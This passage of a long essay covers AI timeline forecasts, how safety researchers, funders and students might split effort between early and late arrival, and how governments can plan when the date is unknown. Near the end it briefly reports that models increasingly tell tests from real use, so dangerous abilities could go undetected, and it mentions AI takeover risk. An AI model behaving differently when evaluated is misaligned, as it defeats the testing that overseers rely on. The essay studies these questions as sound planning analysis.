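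Factories, for example, took 40 years to switch from steam to electricity and reorganise around it. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced that engine with an electric one and gained little. They gained much more once they realised they could send electricity to each machine separately, which let them arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

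Narayanan's best recent evidence also comes from programming. In September 2026 he wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code for many teams, but that these teams still needed programmers. They were releasing software moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. In 2025 many people had expected that this much automation would make output explode and programmers obsolete. Narayanan expects other jobs to change in the same way as programming. He thinks AI will take over any task that someone can specify clearly, while people do the vaguer work in between, and that their speed will limit the whole process.

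The Princeton group has also tested AI agents on open-ended AI research. The agents fell short in creativity and judgement, although Narayanan thinks they might overcome this soon. Narayanan and Kapoor list the study in *At a glance* as early evidence from two cases.

Outside software, the effects on jobs still look small. The writer Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work once seemed an obvious target for automation. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

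Patel calls the idea that AI is spreading slowly "cope". He points out that skilled immigrants start work at a new company almost immediately, and that AI with human abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes. If companies aren't hiring AI this way, he thinks it is because AI isn't good enough yet. Sevilla and Edelman expected AI to spread within a year or two, perhaps months, because companies can add each new ability to an app that people already have on their phones. AI can also help build the software a company needs to use it.

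Much of this disagreement is about what kind of AI companies will adopt. Today's AI is a tool, and as Narayanan says, people have to reorganise their work to get the most out of it. AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does would need much less reorganisation. If so, slow adoption results largely from the lack of continual learning that Patel described in 2025, and a company that solved that problem would shorten both delays. Other delays would remain, because hospitals would still need regulators' approval and factories would still take time to build.

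This argument predicts slow effects whether or not models improve quickly, so better models don't refute it. Many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned readers that if that disappointment had drawn them to the thesis, they might have misunderstood it. The results in mathematics don't count against the thesis either, but a few years of rapid change in how whole industries work would.

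In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said he considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He says he isn't very worried about that possibility, and he doubts that anything achieved in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kokotajlo expects such a break in 2027, so the two sides now disagree less about how electricity spread than about whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development.

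### How far the sceptics have moved

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier view | Latest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Superintelligence | At least most of a decade away (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |
| Erdil | Automation of remote work | About 2063 (2023), then about 2045 (April 2025) | 2040 (November 2026) |
| LeCun and Gary Marcus | AI that could replace a human worker | Decades away, if ever | About ten years away (2025) |
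| Narayanan | Economy-wide transformation | Decades away (April 2025) | Decades away, unless AI improvement takes off (July 2026) |

Erdil's first date comes from *AI Timelines*, where he gave a median of 40 years until 99% of remote jobs are automated. His latest date is for "full automation", which may include physical work. If it does, his forecast has changed even more than the table shows. The date for LeCun and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, is third-hand. 80,000 Hours takes it from an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, and it predates 2026.

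These revisions all point the same way, but opinion in the field also shifts with recent news. During 2025, models that had improved greatly at mathematics and coding still couldn't reliably book a flight, and many forecasters moved their dates later. Metaculus's date for the first general AI system slipped from July 2031 to November 2033. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they needed another decade. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, uses him as an example of how abruptly the mood then reversed. The reversal came just after Wiblin had finished a piece explaining the 2025 pessimism.

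Other sceptics haven't changed their minds because they don't trust the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's redacted report, which came out shortly before the company planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a reason to treat METR's finding with caution, but it doesn't explain away the results in mathematics, many of which outsiders can check.

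Erdil's median forecast has moved 23 years earlier over about three years. Anyone who expects it to keep getting earlier should already be using an earlier date than his.

### A long tail or a later peak

The missing-ability argument is the most likely of the three to produce a second peak, because companies could scale up a new method within a few years of its discovery. But the forecaster still needs a rough date for the discovery, and that date can't be too close to the early scenario. For example, a forecaster might think that present methods could succeed around 2030 and that, if they don't, a method like LeCun's would succeed around 2036. Even a few years' uncertainty about each date would merge the two scenarios into one peak.

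Benson-Tilsen's dates are late enough to stay separate from those of an early forecast, but they are so spread out that combining the two forecasts produces at most a faint second peak. If AI's ability to learn on the job improves gradually after a poor first version, as Patel expected in 2025, the annual chance of transformative AI rises slowly and there may be no separate peak.

Erdil's forecast has a long tail. A 30% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty imply that, if AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is about 3.5% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. Because this chance is almost constant, the probability, as seen from today, that AI arrives in any particular year declines slowly. The forecast is spread out even though the argument is about a definite amount of compute, because he is unsure both how much compute AI needs and how fast the supply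 will grow.

Slow adoption smooths a forecast even more. In the earlier example, with equally likely scenarios centred on 2032 and 2047, the forecast for the technology has two clear peaks. If the effects follow the technology by anything from 10 to 40 years, the forecast for those effects has a single broad hump in the 2060s.

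## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Someone who wants the arrival of transformative AI to go well could spend next year testing the safety of today's models, or start a book that will take five years to have any effect. The book will come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and the tests will be long out of date if it arrives in 2045.

To compare such projects, a planner can take each possible arrival date and multiply the probability of that date, the leverage of the work if AI arrives then, and the share of the results that will be ready by then. The value of the project is the sum over all dates:

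value = Σ *p*ₜ · *ℓ*ₜ · *r*ₜ

Leverage, *ℓ*, is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if arrival comes at a given date. Forecasters have published many probabilities but very few estimates of leverage, although a threefold change in either has the same effect on how effort should be divided.

### Why effort might count for more if AI comes early

Even with a wide forecast, Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI safety should focus on early arrival. Few people work on the problem today, so each makes up a larger part of the total effort if AI comes soon. They can also aim their work better, because less will have changed by then. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous and that most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater.

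He adds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. One reader doubted that plans for early arrival do so little harm if AI comes late, arguing that Anthropic and other companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify building leading models themselves, which pushes the technology forward. The objection is fair, but it applies much more to people who build AI than to people who test it.

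Extra safety work doesn't always achieve more when the danger is greater. Benson-Tilsen has written that if AGI came within five years, nobody would have learned to control it in time and everyone would die. If he is right, safety research aimed at that scenario achieves almost nothing. Suppose the chance of success, *Q*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people do more work. The gain from a little extra work is then proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*), which is largest when *Q* is 50%. If early arrival lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60%, extra work raises that chance by 2.7 times as much, as Greenblatt expects. A drop from 60% to 2% would instead cut the gain to less than a tenth.

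Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, adds a consideration that both of them leave out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that follows is a good one:

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second factor for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. Both found it highest for 2035, 29% higher than for 2027 in Taylor's estimate and 54% higher in MacAskill's. They think that in 2027 a handful of people would be more likely to seize power with AI's help, and that by 2045 an authoritarian government would be more likely to lead in AI. So if the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, a person should concentrate on 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much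 in that scenario.

They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They should plan for dates nearer 2035. Other work aims to make the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups or improving public debate. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for 2045, because a takeover is less likely to undo what they achieve if transformative AI arrives that late. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his position, but he isn't convinced.

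They warn that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. The adjustment is also small compared with the gap between Ord and Greenblatt, whose odds of arrival within five years differ fourfold.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But in his Forethought essay he says that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He thinks they underrate projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, finishing a PhD, training students, or rising through a government department.

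After his book *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought there was no time to write another. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication, and at least another year to find readers. But he gives only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. He accepts a one in five chance of regretting it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists choosing the plan that "minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a planning error.

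The 80% figure depends on whose forecast one uses. Under Greenblatt's forecast, a five-year project keeps about half its value. At the top of the AI Futures Project's range, TED-AI has a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the same project keeps at most 35% of its value in expectation. If we draw a smooth curve through Ord's figures, a ten-year project keeps about 57%.

A person's best option is often several times better than her second best, so it can lose even half its value and still be the best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time once she allows for AI.

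He supports this with projects he has seen grow. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which Ord hadn't heard of. It now employs hundreds of people. These cases show how large the benefits can be, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. Anyone estimating the value of a new organisation should also count organisations that closed after a few years.

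Ord acknowledges that the 80% figure leaves out leverage. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But a late project may also lose less than the calculation implies. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that researchers working with AI, or AI researchers working alone, could take up an unfinished research programme once they become available. This is plausible for written-up technical research, but it doesn't apply to a half-built organisation or a student in her second year.

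Work finished after transformative AI arrives may also still matter. Greenblatt has endorsed rough estimates that only 15% of the important decisions about AI will be made before 2029, and 40% after 2036. A book published in 2031 could still influence many of those decisions, even if AI had automated AI research by then.

A long project also has to suit the world in which it finishes. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may be in double digits. He therefore advises people to rely less on the details of today's politics and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. He also advises them to avoid claims that will discredit them if transformative AI comes late, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

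### Comparing an early project with a long one

A small model with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. An early-focused project is worth *m* if AI arrives within five years, and 0.5 if it arrives later, because some of the work transfers. A long project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years and *L* if it arrives later. With a probability *p* of arrival within five years,

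value of the early project = *pm* + 0.5(1 − *p*)

value of the long project = (1 − *p*)*L*

The long project is better if *L* is greater than 0.5 + *pm*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of arrival within five years | Value of early project if AI comes early (*m*) | Long project is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.5 |

The top row uses Ord's probability and no extra leverage. In that row, a long project is the better choice even if it is worth somewhat less under late arrival than the early project is under early arrival. In the bottom row, which is closer to Greenblatt's view, the long project has to be worth three and a half times as much as an early project would be with *m* = 1. Some fields and organisations may be that valuable, but most five-year projects aren't.

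If *L* is 2 and *m* is 3, the two projects are equally good when the chance of early arrival is one in three. Ord puts that chance at 20% and Greenblatt at 50%, so they could give a student opposite advice even if they agreed about everything else.

Greenblatt's claim that early work stays useful if AI arrives late matters most to people who don't share his forecast. That usefulness accounts for 0.4 of the early project's value of 0.6 in the top row, but only 0.25 of 1.75 in the bottom row. Nesov's argument matters more in the bottom row. If an unfinished long project is worth 1 instead of nothing when AI comes early, the value *L* must exceed there drops from 3.5 to 2.5.

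### Splitting a community's effort

In this model, everyone with the same estimates should choose the same kind of project. That is reasonable advice for one person but not for a thousand, because the thousandth person to work on a problem usually adds less than the tenth.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains why returns might be roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, and plausible guesses range over several powers of ten, so going from 100 to 200 researchers is about as likely to solve the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more researcher would then be proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total amount of work people will do on the problem before they need the answer.

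If a community puts a share *s* of its effort into early arrival and the rest into late arrival, and each part helps only in its own scenario, the total value is

*pm* ln *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*)

where *m* is now how much more the outcome depends on effort if AI comes early. The best split is the one at which moving a little effort either way gains nothing:

*s* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

With a 20% chance of early arrival and equal leverage, the share of effort for early arrival is 20%. If leverage is three times as high for early arrival, the share rises to 43%, and if the chance of early arrival is also 50%, it rises to 75%. So even on assumptions close to Greenblatt's, a quarter of the effort should go to late arrival. If early work also helps when AI comes late, with a unit of it then worth 0.5 compared with 3 for a unit of long-term work, the three early shares rise to 24%, 51%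 and 90%.

These shares apply to everyone's combined effort, so a funder deciding where to give her next million should compare them with how others already divide their effort. If she thinks 75% of effort should go to early arrival and 90% already does, she should fund long projects, even though she expects AI to come soon.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks this is roughly the situation today, and that people trying to reduce the risk put too much of their effort into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years. He suggests this could happen even if their forecasts were correct. Each funder might rank projects by the same shared forecast and pay for only the few at the top. If nobody checks what the others have funded, projects that need thirty years get nothing. One of his examples is research on raising human intelligence, so that more capable people could work on AI safety later. When he proposes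 such projects, almost everyone turns them down on the grounds that AGI will arrive within a decade.

In a comment on Ord's essay, Michael Dickens disputed the claim that the community is well prepared for early arrival. He thinks the community puts too much effort into making AI safe and too little into delaying it, and that the sooner AI comes, the less likely safety research is to finish in time. He is also worried about research on problems that would remain even if people could make AI do what they intend. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he asks the people doing this research to explain what they would do if AI came early. His best answer is to pause AI development.

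Ord and Benson-Tilsen could both be right. People may choose a research topic because they expect AI soon and then plan fifteen years of work on it. That work would come too late for early arrival, and it might rely too heavily on present AI methods to help with late arrival. To find out how well a community has hedged, someone would have to list its projects with the date by which each should produce results. Ord isn't sure of his impression, because it is hard to know the full range of what people are working on.

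### Which work to do first

Some work is less valuable when done too soon. Ord explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or may solve something that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

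Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. A movement's direction is easier to change before it has spent years going the wrong way. A person who acquires a skill early has longer to use it. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. And some research has to go through many stages in order, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

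In 2014, Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to growth, training and setting priorities, followed by direct research on specific risks. He relied on an expert survey whose median dates were 25 to 35 years away. That decade is over, and his own median is now about twelve years away. By his 2014 reasoning, the time for direct research has largely come. Training and recruitment can still help, but their benefits have fewer years to compound.

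Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that uncertainty about the date gives a further reason to do direct work early. Many people will get a chance to work on AI that arrives in fifty years, but only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon. He compared arrival within 20 years ("soon") with arrival in the 50 years after that ("later"). With logarithmic returns, the value of a little more work on each compares as

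value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) · (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) · (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will do on it. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

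That calculation assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows exponentially and a 1% boost now makes it 1% larger permanently. The comparison then depends only on the two probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each scenario. The medians gave a ratio of 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two results.

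The estimates varied so much that the direct-work calculation gives 0.12 using the lowest answer to each question and 153 using the highest. He concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one beats a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought that separate projects for each scenario might work better than a single strategy for both.

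His "soon" period runs to 2035, and forecasts have changed a lot since he wrote. On a smooth reading of Ord's present forecast, arrival before 2035 is about as likely as arrival in the fifty years after. Replacing 0.22 with 1 and keeping the other inputs the same raises the results to 15 and 3, so both calculations now favour preparing for arrival by 2035. The other inputs have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015. This doesn't count against Ord's five-year book, which would be ready in time for much of that period.

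### How fast to spend money

Money keeps better than research does, so a funder who is unsure of the date has the option of saving. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find how much funders should spend each year. A single funder divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and the rest of the money earns returns. More research and influence raise the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses the spending plan with the largest value of

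∫ *p*(*t*) · *Q*(*t*) · e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) describes the forecast, *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*, and *d*, about 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

On Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the other inputs, the funder should spend the following share of capital per year, averaged over 2022 to 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
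|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(The ranges cover the slightly different figures they give in different places.) They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. In most cases the best plan was 5–15% better than spending only the returns on the money.

If AGI is probably near, a hard problem is a reason to spend quickly, because there won't be another chance. If AGI is probably far off, the same difficulty is a reason to save until there is enough money to reach the point where each additional dollar makes more difference.

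A funder with a late forecast may still do best to spend heavily now if influence will become expensive. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI developers in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. They also guess that influence fades by half in about three years. Research can't fully replace influence, so a funder who waits could miss the period when it is affordable. Cook and Corlouer thought that period might already have passed. Saving money in case AI comes late, despite an early forecast, was worthwhile only under a few unusual combinations of assumptions.

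The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and its creators think its biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research funded by others. Their estimate of the movement's wealth also became outdated within weeks, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. He held $17 billion of the estimated total of about $32 billion. The risk of such losses is a reason to spend sooner. But in the model, a funder with much less money should save a larger share of it, so the loss doesn't clearly justify a higher spending rate.

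A funder reading the table today should also compare the number of years remaining rather than the calendar dates. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, which corresponds to a median of 2034 now. Ord's 2038 is twelve years away, so it falls between the first and second columns.

### Choosing a career

A person choosing a career can't prepare for every possible arrival date, and doesn't need to if others are covering the rest. She should look for the dates at which her work would matter most. Someone already working on safety at a leading AI company can affect what happens in 2028, but a seventeen-year-old mostly can't, however likely arrival in 2028 is. Benson-Tilsen advises people who would be no help within five years to stop worrying about that and work on something that would help in twenty or fifty.

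Training has a simple break-even point if we assume a constant annual chance of arrival, *h*. Suppose a person's work counts equally in every year until AI arrives and not at all afterwards, and she achieves nothing while training. Then *T* years of training are worthwhile only if they multiply her yearly output by more than

1 / (1 − *h*)^*T*

If the chance of transformative AI arriving is 5% a year, a four-year PhD has to make her at least 23% more productive to be worthwhile. That figure rises to 75% if the chance is 13% a year, which is roughly what an even chance within five years implies. Accounting for retirement would raise both figures a little. Many PhDs would meet the 23% threshold in a technical field, where it is hard to get research work without one. If the threshold is 75%, she has good reason to look for a job that teaches the same skills.

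The people whom advisers and funders support also need time before they can have an effect. Taylor and MacAskill think that outreach to school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for backing candidates for state office, who may need a decade to reach positions with national influence. Building up AI safety research in China also takes a long time, and is more likely to matter if transformative AI arrives late, when a Chinese developer may be in the lead. Detailed plans for using today's safety methods are most valuable if transformative AI arrives in the next year or two.

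### Planning for the median of a split forecast

Planning for the median date works especially badly for someone whose forecast has two peaks. The forecaster described earlier puts a 45% chance on AI arriving before 2032, 10% on 2032 through 2045, and 45% on later dates, so her median is about 2038. If she treats 2038 as a deadline, she will accept a project that will be ready at the start of 2037 and reject one that will be ready at the start of 2040, although their chances of being ready in time are nearly the same, at 51% and 49%. A plan that relies on the companies, laws and officials of the late 2030s is even worse, because it helps only if AI arrives in the period she considers least likely.

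A community has to start its slowest projects while early arrival still looks likely, but it can put off most PhDs and books until it knows more, with a moderate drop in their chance of being ready in time. In the earlier example, with scenarios centred on 2032 and 2047, the chance that the early scenario is right drops from 50% to 14% if AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2034. With three times the leverage on early arrival, the early share of effort should then fall from 75% to 33%, which frees many people to start long projects. But in the late scenario, a ten-year project that starts in January 2034 has a 69% chance of being ready in time, compared with 95% if it starts in January 2027. For a twenty-year project, the same delay cuts the chance from 50% to 12%.

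## Public policy when the date is unknown

Governments face the same uncertainty as funders and students, but their decisions bind everyone and are hard to reverse. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns them against assuming whichever credible date is convenient. A minister who does this can cite an expert in support, but will have no plan if transformative AI arrives at a different time.

The other error is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until transformative AI is almost here, when only the bluntest measures will still be possible. More than 200 economists and AI researchers made a similar point about the economy in a joint statement, "We Must Act Now", according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

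Certainty may never come in time, but some questions should get clearer by particular dates. If Todd is right about the limits on chips and lithography machines, the growth of compute between 2028 and 2032 will show how strict those limits are. Waiting for a specific piece of evidence can be sensible if the policy can still take effect afterwards.

### Flexible, adaptive and robust policy

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to spend less time asking when AGI will arrive and more time asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how likely either is.

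The RAND researchers want policy to be flexible, adaptive and robust. They don't match a specific policy to each quality, but examples are easy to find. Flexibility is the ability to pursue different aims as circumstances change. For example, a government team that can test unreleased models could check whether they help people make bioweapons this year and measure how well they automate office work next year. Adaptiveness is the ability to respond to developments nobody foresaw. The economist Anton Korinek has suggested a small basic income that the government could raise when necessary, so it wouldn't have to design a new benefit during a crisis. Robustness is the ability to withstand shocks. Stockpiles of protective equipment, for example, help in a pandemic whether or not AI played a part in causing it.

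Sarma and colleagues think flexibility matters most, since AI may outpace any fixed investment. They acknowledge that if the heads of AI companies are right that transformative AI will arrive within one to four years, much of the preparation they describe may come too late.

Their recommendation to fund American AI research, talent and computing infrastructure continuously, whatever the forecast, depends on the date more than they suggest. They argue that stopping and starting is expensive and lets competitors catch up. But this funding also brings transformative AI closer, so someone who thinks early arrival is dangerous can't count it among the measures that do well in every scenario.

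### Choosing a policy that is acceptable at every date

An official who maximises expected value weights a policy's value under each arrival date by the probability of that date, and picks the policy with the highest total. If she uses robust decision-making, she doesn't have to settle the probabilities. She looks for a policy that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if in any given future some other policy would do better.

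The two methods can disagree. In this table, invented scores from 0 to 100 show how well three policies would turn out. The last two columns give the expected score for an official who assigns probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% to the three periods, and for one who assigns 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Policy | AI arrives before 2032 | 2032–2045 | After 2045 | Expected score, 20% early | Expected score, 50% early |
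|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits at once | 90 | 50 | 10 | 42 | 62 |
| Evaluators, reporting rules and reserve powers | 50 | 60 | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Wait for clear evidence | 5 | 65 | 90 | 63 | 40 |

To maximize expected value, the first official should wait and the second should impose strict limits at once. If both instead decide that no outcome below 40 is acceptable, they will choose the middle policy. This agreement is the main attraction of robust decision-making for a government whose advisers disagree as much as Ord and Greenblatt do.

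The rule has weaknesses too. Choosing the minimum score is a value judgement. Applied strictly, the rule would also rule out waiting even if early arrival had only a one in a million chance. Planners therefore have to exclude some futures as too unlikely, which requires at least rough probabilities.

Part of the disagreement in the table comes from the scoring. If being unprepared for early arrival would be a catastrophe, scored at −100 instead of 5, waiting would have an expected score of only 42 for the first official, and the middle policy would be best on expected value as well. Before arguing about method, officials should check whether their scores allow for how bad the worst outcomes could be.

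### The price of keeping options open

Governments have good reason to favor measures that leave later choices open. A government that trains evaluators now can still impose strict limits in 2029, when it will know more, whereas a detailed law passed now may be hard to change. This reasoning assumes that the evidence will arrive while there is still time to use it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts helped to produce the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

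Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Major legislation also takes years. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, AI that can do one-hour tasks when officials start drafting a law will be able to do tasks of about three working months when the law takes effect three years later.

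The evidence can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. AI companies have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

A simple calculation shows how good the warning has to be. Suppose strict limits cost 15 units whenever a government imposes them, and prevent a loss of 100 if AI comes early. The government can act now, or wait and act only on a warning. If AI does come early, the warning arrives in time with probability *q*. With a probability *p* of early arrival,

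expected cost of acting now = 15

expected cost of waiting = *p*[15*q* + 100(1 − *q*)]

If early arrival has a 20% chance, waiting is the better choice as long as *q* is above 29%. If the chance is 50%, *q* has to be above 82%. False alarms would make waiting less attractive, while preparation makes it more so, because a government with a drafted law and trained inspectors can act on a later warning.

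The harm from acting too early is easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly designed limits might also stop people from using AI for defence. Nobody can count the projects that would have succeeded but that researchers would never begin. The harm from acting too late, such as a dangerous model in use without safeguards, would be obvious and easy to blame on someone.

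People who favour early action often argue that governments should err on the side of preparing, because being unprepared is much worse than wasting effort. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Strict control can be extremely expensive. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives the example of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though inspectors had enriched uranium to look for.

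### Which measures depend on the date

Measurement, incident reporting and security are worth having whenever transformative AI arrives. A government needs staff who can test models to tell whether a danger is near, and it needs them just as much if AI improves slowly and companies exaggerate its progress. Reporting rules make developers produce evidence that outsiders can't gather themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, describes such reporting as a way for policymakers to help research on AI risks. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too soon to know how useful they will be.

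Protecting hospitals, power grids and unreleased models from hackers is also worthwhile no matter when transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, without waiting for companies to sell it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. For security, they advise governments to assume the earlier of the plausible dates, since building an evaluation laboratory ten years too soon is a much smaller mistake than being unprepared for a dangerous ability.

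Other measures are urgent only if transformative AI comes early. Examples include strict safety requirements for the next generation of models and an agreed procedure for halting a training run, with named officials who can use it at short notice. If transformative AI is thirty years away, rules written around today's models will be obsolete long before they are needed.

Measures that work through schools, careers or the tax system are worthwhile only if they have time to take effect. A new curriculum won't help workers who lose their jobs in 2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour policy can respond to observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity, but this works only if governments have already built the systems for paying benefits. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that people keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up, so governments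 have to start building those systems now, even if they wait for the data before raising payments.

### Korinek's scenarios and Toner's buffers

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, proposed that economic policymakers prepare for three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in twenty years, and AGI in five. He was very unsure which was right and gave each a probability above 10%. He recommended that governments test how their taxes, benefits and financial rules would perform in each scenario and reform whatever fails. He also recommended that expert teams keep revising the probabilities, using AI benchmarks, investment, adoption and economic statistics.

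In Korinek's economic model, wages rise at first in all three scenarios because human labour is still scarce, but in the two AGI scenarios they collapse as the economy gets close to AGI. Rising wages are therefore no evidence that AGI is far away. A government that follows the advice to base labour policy on observed effects, and so waits for wages to fall before it prepares, could be very late.

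In January 2025, Korinek said in UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025) that he hoped planning for several scenarios would keep policymakers from relying on one prediction. The International Monetary Fund tried this method that December at a workshop co-organised with a group Korinek leads. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Participants compared two five-year paths, one where regulation, infrastructure and public resistance slow the spread of AI, and one where it spreads rapidly across the economy. In both, governments risk losing tax revenue from wages just as more people need support. The participants wanted benefits that can grow quickly and don't depend on having a job.

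Both paths assume rapid technical progress, so the exercise didn't test policies against a world where present methods stall. This omission is odd because many experts still expect AGI around the middle of the century. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, from modest to extreme change. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Korinek states his affiliation with the institute in *Transformative AI* (2026), the slides for his June lecture at the Bank of England.

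Scenarios also go out of date. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, explains that officials first developed a set in 2023 and published it in 2025. Departments have used it widely, but those two years are a large part of the notice a government would get if Korinek's five-year scenario came true.

Helen Toner's proposal in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* doesn't depend on knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Toner starts from the fact that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands indefinitely would have to monitor more and more people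 and would still become less effective at it.

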